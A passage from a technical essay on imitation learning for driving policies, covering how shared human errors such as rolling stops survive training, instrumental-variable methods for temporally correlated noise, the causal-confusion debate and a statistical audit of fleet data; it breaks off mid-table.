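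Training weakly counteracts the blurring. A policy that gives every situation the same 2.07% chance of error has an average loss of about 0.1007, and a policy that recognises the hidden signs has 0.0986. Learning where people make errors can therefore lower the network's loss by about 2%. A bigger network or a better camera may bring back an error that the previous version had averaged away.

Blurring can just as easily remove a correct local practice. In much of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. Suppose that 95% of drivers wait at intersections with such a sign, but the network can't read the sign and pools these intersections with nine times as many where only 2% wait. Drivers then wait in only 11.3% of the pooled examples, so the sharpened policy turns right on red, even where the local drivers were right to wait. Only the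 outside standard, here the traffic law, distinguishes this case from the hedge.

### When imitators beat the people they imitate

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied the favourable side of pooling: when can a model outperform everyone who supplied its data? They assume that each recorded situation comes from one of several experts, picked at random, and that the model learns the mixture of their behaviour perfectly. They measure performance by a reward for each action, and prove four propositions:

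1. A model that samples from the mixture cannot beat the best expert, because its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards.
2. If always taking the most probable action beats the best expert, then so does sampling at every temperature below some threshold. The converse also holds.
3. A low temperature is enough to beat a single expert who knows the best action but sometimes acts at random.
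4. It is also enough when each expert is perfect in one part of the task and acts at random in the others, provided that the test covers at least two parts.

The last two results depend on the mistakes being random. Suppose ten chess players face a position with twenty legal moves, one of them best. One player knows the best move and the other nine pick at random. The best move gets 14.5% of the probability and every other move gets 4.5%, so sharpening selects the best move. If two of the nine instead always choose the same bad move, that move gets 23.5% and the best one gets 13.5%, so sharpening selects the bad move.

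Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on real chess. They trained networks with 50 million parameters, called ChessFormers, to predict the next move from the text of games on the website Lichess, without being given the board or the rules. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, a second from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500, where a higher rating means stronger play. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two reached ratings of about 1500, well above any player in their data. The third did not outperform the players it learned from.

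The improvement came mostly from a few positions. In games by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. That fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%, so even at the lower temperature the model chose a different move about 70% of the time. Many second-best moves are good, but the move the pooled players favoured was often not the best one.

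Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its data were less diverse, and stronger players' choices did vary less in positions common enough to measure. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player is not just an erratic 2000-rated one. Players rated 1500 may instead share mistakes that 2000-rated players don't make. Three models are weak evidence for this, and the diversity measure leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. The experiment also measured overall strength and did not look for traps that most weak players fall into, where the theory predicts sharpening would do harm. A chess rating, like the 0.1% in the table, can improve while play in one kind of position gets worse.

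### Who supplies the examples

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider shared mistakes in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* and distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources. In skill denoising, independent errors cancel out. In skill selection, each source contributes mostly what it knows well. In skill generalization, the model combines knowledge from several sources to answer questions that none of them could.

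They tested these on simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. For denoising, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and held wrong beliefs about the rest, drawn independently of the other experts' beliefs. A small language model trained on a hundred such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. When it sampled, it was about as accurate as the experts. The wrong beliefs were scattered over many answers, so the correct answer was usually the most common one, even though only about 20% of the experts knew it.

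Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case a majority vote offers no guarantee. Skill selection can still work if people speak up mainly about what they know. With enough experts who did so, the model's answers were nearly all correct, although each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. For two experts, a and b, they prove that plain imitation can beat both only if

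E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here rₐ and r_b are the rewards the two experts would earn in a given situation, gₐ and g_b are their shares of the data there, and E is the average over test situations. In short, the better expert in each situation should tend to supply more of the data.

For example, suppose driver A always stops properly at intersection X and never at Y, and driver B does the opposite. Each stops properly half the time. If A supplies 80% of the clips at X and B supplies 80% at Y, a policy that samples from the demonstrated actions at each intersection will stop properly 80% of the time at both. If the shares are reversed, it will stop properly only 20% of the time.

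Nobody has published figures on whether drivers in a real fleet supply the most data where they drive well or where they drive badly, but there is reason to worry. Most clips of an intersection come from people who drive through it every day. They may know it best, or they may have learned that they can get away with rolling through without stopping, as a newsletter reader suspected of the drivers in a right-turn lane. Chess players don't choose their positions by daily routine, and experts usually write about what they know, but commuters supply data about their commute whether or not they drive it well.

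Skill generalization gives less help with copied errors. In the experiments, the model did much worse on questions that required facts from two different experts. It answered 34% of them correctly, or over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Guessing from how often names occurred together got 20%. A driving policy might likewise combine what it learned elsewhere to stop correctly at an intersection that no demonstrator had visited. But there are plenty of demonstrations at the hedge, and the loss rewards the policy for matching them.

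### "Common and incorrect"

The best-known industry version of this argument comes from Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems to carmakers. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, slides from a 2024 talk, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, wrote that the objective of end-to-end imitation "prefers 'common & incorrect' over 'rare & correct'". Their examples were drivers who roll through stop signs, rude drivers who cut in line, and reckless drivers.

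Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument, but readers can check the argument without trusting the company. In the same slides, Mobileye promotes its own design, which divides the work among separate modules and hand-written calculations, over Tesla's end-to-end network. Mobileye (2026) has since announced its own robotaxi service, due to start in a US city in 2027.

It holds up for rolling stops, with one correction. The loss itself does not make the policy discard the rare correct action. If 30% of drivers stop fully, the policy with the lowest loss gives a full stop a probability of 30%. The full stop disappears only when the policy sharpens. (At Tesla's figure of 0.5% it would be nearly gone either way.)

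The slides' other two examples, rudeness and recklessness, are weaker. Only a minority of drivers cut in line, and even fewer are reckless. If 5% of drivers cut in, a policy that samples does so 5% of the time and a sharpened policy never does. Rudeness would survive sharpening only where it is the local custom, such as at an exit ramp where most people merge at the last moment. Whether an error survives sharpening depends on how common it is in its own context, a distinction the slides don't draw.

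Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz note that developers of language models add training on human ratings because a reward can distinguish correct from incorrect. Such a reward is an outside standard, and Mobileye's is a set of safety calculations called RSS. Mobileye's design also takes a majority vote among camera, radar and lidar. According to the slides, if each sensor fails with a small probability ε, the vote fails with a probability of order ε². With ε at one in a thousand, that is about three in a million. This assumes the sensors fail independently, just as ChessFormer depended on independent blunders, but heavy rain could affect all three at once.

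Citing Elon Musk, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz (2024) wrote in an earlier post, in *Autonomous decisions*, that the rolling stops had to be removed from the training data before an end-to-end system could learn to stop. The hand-written rules that such a system was supposed to eliminate had therefore moved into the code that selects the data, where the two writers think bugs may be harder to find.

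### How rare is too rare to copy?

Mobileye's second argument concerns rare situations, including those where every demonstrator behaves well. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) analyse a toy network with one hidden layer, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a basic method that slightly adjusts the network's weights after each example or small batch. Nine-tenths of the training examples are of one common kind that has two equally correct answers, and the data show one of them at random. The rest are many different rare inputs, each with a single right answer.

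Consider a rare input that appears with probability p. Over T training steps it appears about pT times, and each time it nudges the relevant weight in the same direction, so the signal grows as pT. The common examples nudge that weight too, but at random, since either answer may turn up. Random nudges accumulate only as √T. They also point in all sorts of directions in a space of d dimensions, which leaves a fraction of about 1/√d of each nudge along the direction that matters. The noise is therefore about √(T/d), and

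signal / noise ≈ p√(Td)

The network learns the rare input reliably only if this ratio is at least about 1, so T must be at least about 1/(d·p²). Learning an input that is a hundred times rarer takes ten thousand times as many steps and a hundred times as many examples of that input.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua were thinking of floods and skids, but a network also has to learn a local bad habit before it can copy it. By this formula with d = 1,000, learning a context that makes up 0.1% of the data takes about a thousand steps, while learning a single intersection that supplies one example in ten million takes about a hundred billion. The absolute numbers mean little, because the formula leaves out constants and a real driving network has no obvious d. But the gap between them suggests that a fleet will copy a habit found at every hidden stop sign long before it copies one found at a single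 address. Until then, the network treats that address like the places it resembles, and the blurring described earlier keeps it from learning either the local bad habit or any useful local knowledge.

In the same post, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that collecting more data is far too slow a way to deal with rare events. If the i-th most common rare input has a probability proportional to 1/i^β, with β above 1, the error falls as T to the power −(β − 1)/(2β), where T is the amount of data. When β is 1.25, the exponent is −0.1, so cutting the error a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times as much data. They say this matches the Chinchilla scaling law for language models, whose exponent they put below 0.1.

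Others report a different exponent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the source of the Chinchilla law, models the loss as a constant plus two terms, one that falls with the size of the network and one that falls with the amount of data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives their exponents as 0.34 and 0.28, respectively. At 0.28, cutting the data term a hundredfold takes about 14 million times as much data, which is trillions of times less than Mobileye's figure.

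Which errors survive also depends on the training method. Engineers usually train large networks with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that SGD learns rare classes of answer slowly and that Adam copes much better, which could undercut Mobileye's analysis. But Adam's advantage may depend on how common rare items are. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) study a model in which a simplified version of Adam beats plain gradient descent when rare items are as numerous as rare words are in text (β = 1). It scales worse when β is above 1, as Mobileye assumes. Their model has no random sampling noise, so it doesn't settle the question for driving.

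The part of Mobileye's argument least open to doubt does not depend on a scaling law. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. If such scenes have probability p and the policy fails in all of them, the failures add only about p to the average loss, so fixing them would barely lower the loss that training minimizes. The paper gives this as a reason to use Meteor, Mobileye's in-house tool for finding such failures. The same arithmetic applies to the hidden signs, where a policy that was always wrong had an overall error rate of 0.1%.

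### Speeds, positions and whole manoeuvres

So far the policy has chosen from a short list of actions, but speeds and steering angles vary continuously, so the most common action can depend on how engineers divide them into ranges. Suppose that 30% of drivers stop completely at a sign and 70% roll through, at speeds spread evenly over seven equal ranges. If the policy treats each range as a separate action, each gets 10%, and the policy stops because a full stop is the most probable action. If the engineers use one wide range for all rolling speeds, the policy rolls through, even though it learned from the same drivers.

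A manoeuvre is also a sequence of actions. Suppose 40% of drivers brake firmly and stop behind the line, 30% brake gently and stop in the crosswalk, and 30% brake gently and roll through. The legal stop is the most common whole manoeuvre, but a policy that picks the most probable action at each moment never makes it, because it starts by braking gently, as 60% of drivers do.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that compounding errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous and the learner doesn't know how the system will respond to them. Compounding errors of this kind made comma.ai's first design drift.

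*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo planner that works very differently from a simple vote. It uses a network trained to predict continuous motion as a sequence of discrete steps. In simulation, the policy samples 128 possible plans and picks the one with the smallest average distance to all the others, with a bonus for progress along the route. It carries out the first tenth of a second of that plan, then repeats the process.

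Without the bonus, this picks a plan from the middle of the set, which need not be the most common one. For stopping positions along the road, it picks the median. If 40% of the plans stop behind the stop line, 30% on it and 30% in the crosswalk, a vote picks the legal stop, while the median is on the line. An error that 70% of drivers make in the same direction survives under either rule. The progress bonus can further favor errors, since a car that rolls through a stop sign gets ahead of one that stops.

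Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures in simulation fell steadily as they used more computing power for training. They counted a run as a failure if the car collided or if the distance it covered differed significantly from the human driver's. Their demonstrators were Waymo's own safety drivers, who presumably roll through fewer stop signs than the public. In a fleet that learns from customers, a car could fail by the same measure for stopping at a sign where the customer hadn't.

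## Errors that persist through a recording

Pooling data from many drivers removes most disturbances that push different drivers in different directions. It fails when a disturbance affects both where the car is and what the driver does next. For example, a gust of wind that pushes a car to the right may still be blowing when the driver tries to steer back. In the recordings, the car then seems to return more slowly than the driver intended, and the same is true of cars pushed left by opposite gusts. The gusts average out to zero, but a policy cloned from a million such drives still learns to correct its position too weakly.

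Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) analysed this problem and proposed two remedies in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*. Their examples include a drone pilot flying in persistent wind, a driver whose car has sticky brakes, and shared autonomy, in which an assistance system changes the user's action before the machine carries it out. Fleets may well record this kind of assistance, since when a lane-keeping assistant nudges the wheel, the recorded steering includes movement the driver did not choose.

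### How a gust gets into the policy

Swamy and colleagues describe the recordings with two equations:

s(t) = T(s(t−1), a(t−1))

a(t) = π_E(s(t)) + u(t) + u(t−1)

Here s(t) is the state at step t, a(t) is the recorded action, and T is the rule that turns one state and action into the next state. The expert's intended action is π_E(s(t)). Each u is an independent disturbance with mean zero that affects two actions in a row. For example, u(t−1) alters the action a(t−1), which alters the state s(t), and it also alters the next action a(t). The network's input and the action it has to predict therefore share an unobserved cause, which statisticians call a hidden confounder.

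A simple steering example shows how much harm this does. Let s be the car's distance in metres to the right of the line the driver wants to follow, and let a be the car's sideways movement in one step. The driver tries to correct half of the offset at every step:

s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t)

a(t) = −0.5 s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1)

Suppose each u has a variance of 1. (The size doesn't affect the result.) Combining the equations gives s(t+1) = 0.5 s(t) + u(t) + u(t−1). The position s(t) already contains u(t−1) but not u(t), so its covariance with the two disturbances in a(t) is 1. The variance V of the position must then satisfy V = 0.25V + 2 + 1, where the 2 comes from the two disturbances and the 1 from their overlap with the existing offset. This gives V = 4. Behavioral cloning with squared loss fits a line through the recorded positions and actions, and the slope of that line is

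−0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25

The cloned policy makes only half of the driver's correction. After the wind drops, a driver who starts 1 metre off the line is within 13 cm of it after three steps, while the policy, starting from the same distance, is still 42 cm away. If the same wind affects the policy on the road, the variance of its position is 8 instead of 4, so it swerves about 41% more widely than the drivers it copied.

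On held-out recordings, the wrong policy looks better than the driver's true rule, with a mean squared error of 1.75 compared with 2. The policy lowers its error by using the car's position as a clue to the gust that is still blowing. More recordings make the estimate of −0.25 more precise but don't correct it.

### The previous position as an instrument

An operator could avoid the problem by asking drivers what they meant to do in each situation, but a fleet's customers are not available for that. Swamy and colleagues instead borrow a method from econometrics, the instrumental variable. An instrument is a variable that changes the input but is unrelated to the disturbance that corrupts it. They use the previous state, s(t−1), which has to meet three conditions:

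1. **Independence.** The instrument must be unrelated to the disturbance that the input and the action share. The car reached s(t−1) before the gust u(t−1) began.
2. **Exclusion.** It must affect the action only through the current state. This holds if the driver steers by where the car is now and ignores where it was.
3. **Relevance.** It must carry information about the current state. A car that was far to the right a moment ago is probably still to the right.

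For example, among all the moments when the car was 1 metre to the right one step earlier, the gusts that have started since then average zero. On average, the car is now 0.75 metres to the right and moves 0.375 metres to the left in the next step. Dividing the movement by the position gives −0.5, the driver's true correction.

When a car is 1 metre to the right, it is often there because of a gust that is still pushing it. On average, the wind pushes cars in this position another 0.25 metres to the right, so they move only 0.25 metres to the left, although their drivers were aiming for 0.5.

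The exclusion condition is doubtful for human demonstrators. A driver who takes half a second to react steers by an old position, so with time steps of a twentieth of a second, the previous position affects the action directly. Engineers could give the policy the last half-second of positions as input and use an older one as the instrument, but an older position predicts the car's current position less accurately.

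### DoubIL and ResiduIL

In a linear problem, the instrument's estimate is the ratio of two covariances. Neural networks need a more general rule. Swamy and colleagues look for a policy π that satisfies

E[a(t) − π(s(t)) | s(t−1)] = 0

The policy's errors must therefore average zero for every value of the previous state. The paper gives two algorithms for finding such a policy.

DoubIL trains two policies and needs a simulator:

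1. Train a first policy by ordinary behavioral cloning, bias included.
2. For each recorded state, sample an action from this policy and simulate one step. The resulting state contains new random noise in place of the gust in the recording.
3. Train a second policy so that its actions in the simulated states match, on average, the action that the expert took next in the recording.

The averaging in the last step is essential. The paper's short listing of the algorithm compares each recorded action with a single simulated state. In the steering example, that would give a correction of only about −0.28, because the simulated noise blurs the relation between position and action. Swamy and colleagues averaged over several simulated states for each recorded one in their experiments, which restores the correction to −0.5.

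ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains a policy π against a second network f, which receives only the previous state and tries to predict the policy's error. Training adjusts f to raise the following quantity and π to lower it:

E[2(a(t) − π(s(t))) f(s(t−1)) − f(s(t−1))²]

For any policy, the best f predicts the average error that follows each previous state. If the policy has the cloned correction of −0.25 and the car was 1 metre to the right a step earlier, the best f predicts that the recorded movement will be about 19 cm further left than the policy's. Once the policy has learned −0.5, its errors can't be predicted from the previous position, so the best f predicts zero.

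Comparing either algorithm's policy with an ordinary clone also tests for correlated noise. Swamy and colleagues prove that with ideal estimates, the difference between the two policies in a given state equals the average disturbance there. In the steering example, the difference is 0.25 s, so it grows with distance from the line. If the policies differ greatly after training on plenty of data, the recordings probably contain correlated noise, which matters most in the states where the policies differ most.

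The experiments used three simulated control tasks: landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and making two robots run (HalfCheetah and Ant). The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. Swamy and colleagues added new Gaussian noise and the previous step's noise to each expert action, with standard deviations of 0.5 for the lander, 3 for HalfCheetah and 2 for Ant. They trained every method four times. On the lander, both algorithms came closer than behavioral cloning to the expert's intended actions, especially when there was little data. On the running tasks, both algorithms beat behavioral cloning on every measure and nearly matched the expert once they had enough data.

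These results confirm the theory under favorable conditions. The noise had exactly the form that the equations assume, and the algorithms were given the right instrument.

### When the disturbance lasts longer

A real gust may affect many actions in a row. The previous state is then no longer a valid instrument, because the gust had already begun when the car reached that state. Using a state from before the gust fixes this but makes the instrument weaker. The table extends the steering example to longer disturbances, with the driver's true correction at −0.5 throughout.

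| Actions each disturbance affects | Cloned correction | Correction using the previous state | Correction using a state from before the disturbance | Correlation of that earlier state with the current one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −0.16 | −0.34 | −0.50 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.50 | 0.34 |

With unlimited data, the earlier state gives the right answer, but with limited data, a weak correlation magnifies any estimation error. Swamy and colleagues account for this in their bound, under which the learned policy earns at most c·κ·ε·T² less reward than the expert. Here ε is the remaining error in the condition the algorithms try to satisfy, T is the number of steps, c depends on the shape of the noise, and κ measures how weak the instrument is. In the steering example, κ is 1 divided by the correlation, so it rises from 1.3 to 3.0 down the table.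 Swamy and colleagues also computed κ for a simulated brick sliding on a frozen lake, where it grew as the noise lasted longer.

An operator who doesn't know how long disturbances last has to choose which earlier state to use as an instrument. In *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that DoubIL and ResiduIL performed much worse when each disturbance affected three actions instead of two. They propose trying earlier and earlier states until one passes a test. The test fits a policy whose errors average zero given the candidate state, then checks whether the errors are fully independent of that state. If the instrument is invalid, the errors tend to still depend on the state, for example by varying more in some states than in others.

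The test cannot work in the steering example if the gusts are Gaussian. Zeng and colleagues prove that valid and invalid instruments both pass when the system is linear and all the noise is Gaussian. In the row for three actions, the previous state would pass and give a correction of −0.34. The test works only if the noise isn't Gaussian, or if the system is nonlinear and meets a further condition.

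Some disturbances, such as a tired driver's lean to one side, last for the whole recording, so they affect every earlier state too. Suppose that each driver keeps to a different line, with a standard deviation of 20 cm between drivers, and also wanders around it by 20 cm because of independent disturbances. A clone of the pooled data learns a correction that is too weak, −0.25. Using the previous position as an instrument weakens it further, to about −0.17, and using a position from much earlier gives almost zero, because only the driver's line links positions so far apart. Measuring each position and movement relative to the average for its clip works better, and gives nearly the right correction if the clips are long. The policy's target line then has to come from the average over many drivers.

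### Causes that the driver can see

A driver may also react to something real that the car doesn't record. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of car horns and screeching tyres, which human drivers hear but a self-driving system with only cameras or lidar misses. The policy should reproduce the driver's response to a horn as well as it can, but not the effect of a gust. Both are hidden causes of the recorded action, so a method that treats them alike will get one wrong.

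Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, put both into one equation:

a(t) = π_E(s(t), uᵒ(t)) + uᵉ(t)

The expert sees uᵒ and acts on it, but does not see the noise uᵉ. The main example is airline pricing. The people who set profit margins know about holidays and events that are missing from the data (uᵒ), and changing operating costs (uᵉ) then alter the final price without their knowledge.

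The history of a recording can help a policy infer uᵒ. For instance, if the cars ahead have been pulling over for several seconds, there may be a siren. But recent history also contains traces of uᵉ. DML-IL, the algorithm Shao and colleagues propose, therefore relies on history from at least k steps ago, where k is large enough that the earlier noise is independent of the current noise. It trains one model to generate the last k steps from that older history, then trains the policy on the generated steps. As in DoubIL, the generated steps don't contain the particular disturbance in the recording.

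Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on a simulated pricing task and three simulated robots, Ant, Half Cheetah and Hopper. The robots had to match a changing target speed, which the expert knew but the data did not include. Each method learned from 40 recordings of 500 steps. Ordinary behavioral cloning failed, as did a version that used the history without dealing with the noise. ResiduIL removed much of the noise but could not infer the season or the target speed. DML-IL did best, but its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. In the pricing task with k at 20, it was little better than ResiduIL, because history from 20 steps ago was a poor guide to current demand.

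They also measured the effect of underestimating k. The actual noise lasted 10 steps. Scores are on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert without noise.

| Assumed k | Half Cheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

In Half Cheetah, a moderate mistake did little harm, but the score halved between k = 6 and k = 5, while the pricing policy got steadily worse. An engineer could easily miss such a threshold, since the recordings don't show the true k. Shao and colleagues also made the robot tasks easier by rescaling the recorded positions so that the history contained information about the target speed. A fleet's recordings may contain no such trace of what the driver heard.

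Shao (2025) develops the method in a doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, and writes that engineers generally cannot verify k from data and have to choose it from knowledge of the task. Overestimating k is safe in principle but weakens the instrument. The method also assumes that the noise adds to the action. Wind plausibly does, but the sticky brake may not. If the brake passes on only 80% of the driver's pressure, the disturbance grows with the action, and the derivation no longer holds.

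Other researchers deal with hidden causes by choosing which inputs the policy may use. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated a four-legged robot in a maze where a hidden wind affected both its movement and its compass. Ordinary imitators learned to turn at certain compass readings, and almost never reached the goal once the wind changed. The researchers used a diagram of causes and effects to identify the compass as unsafe, then removed it from the inputs. Behavioral cloning with the remaining inputs reached 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze and 71% in a large one, where small errors had more time to accumulate. Across all the tasks, their own algorithms averaged about 90%.

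This approach works only if the causal diagram is correct and the policy can do without the contaminated input. The robot could manage without its compass, but in the steering example the contaminated input is the car's position, which the policy needs to steer.

### The dispute over causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a better-known problem that looks similar. A policy learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recordings very well, but the policy fails on the road. With the dashboard masked, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians.

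The light predicts so well because drivers usually keep doing what they were just doing. If a driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes 20 images a second, a policy that repeats the last action is wrong only when braking starts and ends, and right on nearly all of the about 60 images in between, even though it would never start to brake on the road.

de Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the inputs of several simulated tasks and Atari games. The policies predicted held-out actions almost perfectly but earned lower rewards or needed many more demonstrations. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V, in which a policy that saw the car's past path predicted the demonstrators better than one that didn't, but averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Their remedy is to train a network that works with any subset of its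 inputs, then find the right subset by asking an expert or by trying the policies out.

De Haan and colleagues call the previous state and action a confounder. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) object in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that a confounder has to be hidden, and the learner in these experiments could see everything that influenced the expert. With unlimited data covering every situation, behavioral cloning would find the right policy. They blame the failures on covariate shift, the drift into unfamiliar situations that also affected comma.ai's first design, combined with too little data or a network that cannot represent the expert's behavior. They add that de Haan and colleagues would be right if there were an unobserved cause.

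Swamy and colleagues agree with this objection, unsurprisingly, since Choudhury and Bagnell co-wrote both papers. They present correlated noise as a case where the hidden cause really exists. Shao and colleagues try to fit the brake light into their framework by treating the road hazard as hidden noise. This fits poorly because the driver brakes when she sees the hazard, so by their own definitions it is a cause the expert can see. They do acknowledge that the earlier work assumes the confounders are observed.

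Spencer and colleagues make the better argument about the word. In the steering example, the cloned correction stays at −0.25 however much data the fleet collects. But in the brake-light example, each new recording adds a moment when the driver starts to brake while the light is off, and enough of those moments would teach the policy to use its view of the road.

The two problems therefore need different remedies. Removing or masking a misleading input can help with the brake light. An instrument would not, because the recorded braking contains no disturbance to remove. Later work on masking or removing inputs includes *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), which focuses on the previous action as the misleading input, and *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which varies the task's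 starting state to determine which observed variables to mask.

Researchers have argued over whether to call this problem causal confusion or covariate shift, but Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) regard it as an unsolved hazard of imitation learning under either name. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, they list cases from driving and robotics and note that each has so far needed its own fix, apart from the general but expensive remedy of asking an expert again during training.

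### Thirty centimetres off centre

Suppose drivers on one road all intend to keep 0.3 metres to the right of the lane's centre, perhaps because oncoming lorries make them nervous, and that this is too close to the cyclists at the edge. With s now measured from the centre of the lane, their actions are

a(t) = −0.5 (s(t) − 0.3) + u(t) + u(t−1)

Behavioral cloning learns −0.25 (s − 0.3), and training with the instrument recovers −0.5 (s − 0.3). Both policies settle 0.3 metres to the right of the centre. The policy trained with the instrument copies the drivers more accurately, so it returns to the wrong line faster after a gust.

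The method defines the right action as the one the expert intended, so it cannot correct an intended action that was a mistake. It also treats some real disturbances as intentions. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise averages zero and count any nonzero average as part of the expert's policy. If the wind on a bridge nearly always blows from the left, the policy learns the wind's usual push to the right as though the drivers had chosen it.

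Swamy and colleagues' test does not detect the shared habit either. The difference between the two policies is 0.25 (s − 0.3), which is zero at s = 0.3, where the drivers want to be. Similarly, if drivers mean to stop in the crosswalk at the stop sign behind the hedge, both policies would stop there. Their agreement would be evidence only that no temporary disturbance had put the drivers in the crosswalk.

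## Finding local errors in the data before training

Comparing drivers with one another can't reveal a habit they all share, so an operator has to compare them with an outside standard. An audit can do this before any training, in five steps:

1. Choose the standard and decide how to measure it, for example "the front bumper stops behind the painted line".
2. Divide the recordings into contexts.
3. In each context, count the passes to which the rule applied and the passes in which the driver broke it.
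4. Test whether there are more violations than chance would produce at the usual rate.
5. Watch the clips from the contexts that fail the test.

The standard comes first because an operator who has already seen the counts may be tempted to loosen it until common behaviour passes.

Counting only the passes to which a rule applied can completely change the measured violation rate, but this step is easy to neglect. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, turned German traffic law for dual carriageways into logical formulas and checked them against recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China. When they divided unsafe lane changes by the full length of the recordings, the rate was negligible. When they counted only the moments when a car was changing lanes, about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind.

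### Checks that miss a shared error

Engineers already run several checks on their data, but a shared error can pass all of them. The most common check is prediction loss on held-out recordings, which improves when a network learns where people make errors.

How closely a model matches the recorded driver is also a poor guide to how well it drives in general. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 entries to a Waymo driving challenge and found only a mild relation between how closely a model matched the recorded path and its score based on human ratings. One of the closest matches scored much lower on this measure than most other entries. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) tested 83 planners in a simulator where each action affects what happens next. It found almost no correlation between a planner's distance from the recorded path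 and how well it drove in the simulator.

The operator can also check for outliers, which are recordings that differ from the rest. At a stop sign where 70% of drivers roll through, the outliers are the recordings of the 30% who stop. If the operator deletes half of those recordings as unusual, the share of rolling stops rises to 82%.

Averages over the whole pool dilute local errors. The hidden stop signs in the earlier example raised the overall error rate by only 0.07 percentage points, and ordinary variation can be far larger. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the public driving dataset nuPlan, 0.88% of road users in the training split crossed a solid line, compared with 1.76% in the validation split.

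### Five violations in twenty passes

Suppose an operator has recordings from 100,000 places, with 20 passes at each, and drivers break the rule on 2% of passes at an ordinary place. If the passes are independent, the probability of five or more violations at an ordinary place is

P(X ≥ 5) = Σₖ C(20, k) · 0.02ᵏ · 0.98²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000039

where k runs from 5 to 20 and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k passes out of 20. Flagging every place with at least five violations therefore gives about four false alarms. If drivers at some place break the rule 30% of the time, the same formula with 0.3 and 0.7 gives a 76% chance of catching it.

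With a threshold of four violations, the audit catches 89% of such places and raises about 60 false alarms. Watching four 30-second clips from each of those 60 places takes two hours, which is little work compared with retraining a driving model. A common statistical correction, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, would require seven violations and catch only 39% of the bad places. This correction makes little sense here because someone will watch the clips anyway.

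These numbers depend on the passes being independent, and repeated passes by the same commuter aren't. Suppose that 2% of drivers always break the rule, everyone else always obeys it, and the 20 passes at each place come from four commuters with five passes each. The average violation rate is still 2%, but one offender is enough to flag a place, and about 7,800 ordinary places will have at least one. The operator should therefore count drivers instead of passes. This is difficult when the clips are anonymous, but the company could have each car send at most one clip from any place.

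If the background rate is 5% instead of 2%, the threshold of five produces about 257 false alarms. An operator can estimate the rate from similar places, but if they are too similar, they may share the error and the comparison will miss it. For example, if drivers stop in the crosswalk at all hidden stop signs, comparing one of these signs with the others shows no excess. So the operator should also list every context with a high violation rate, whether or not it stands out from its neighbours. Contexts with rates above one half take priority, because sharpening would raise those rates to 100%.

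### Places with few passes

Most addresses in a fleet's data will have far fewer than 20 passes from different drivers. For each number of passes, the table gives a threshold that keeps the number of false alarms below ten.

| Passes per place | Violations needed | False alarms among 100,000 ordinary places | Chance of catching a 30% error | Chance of catching a 70% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 16% | 84% |
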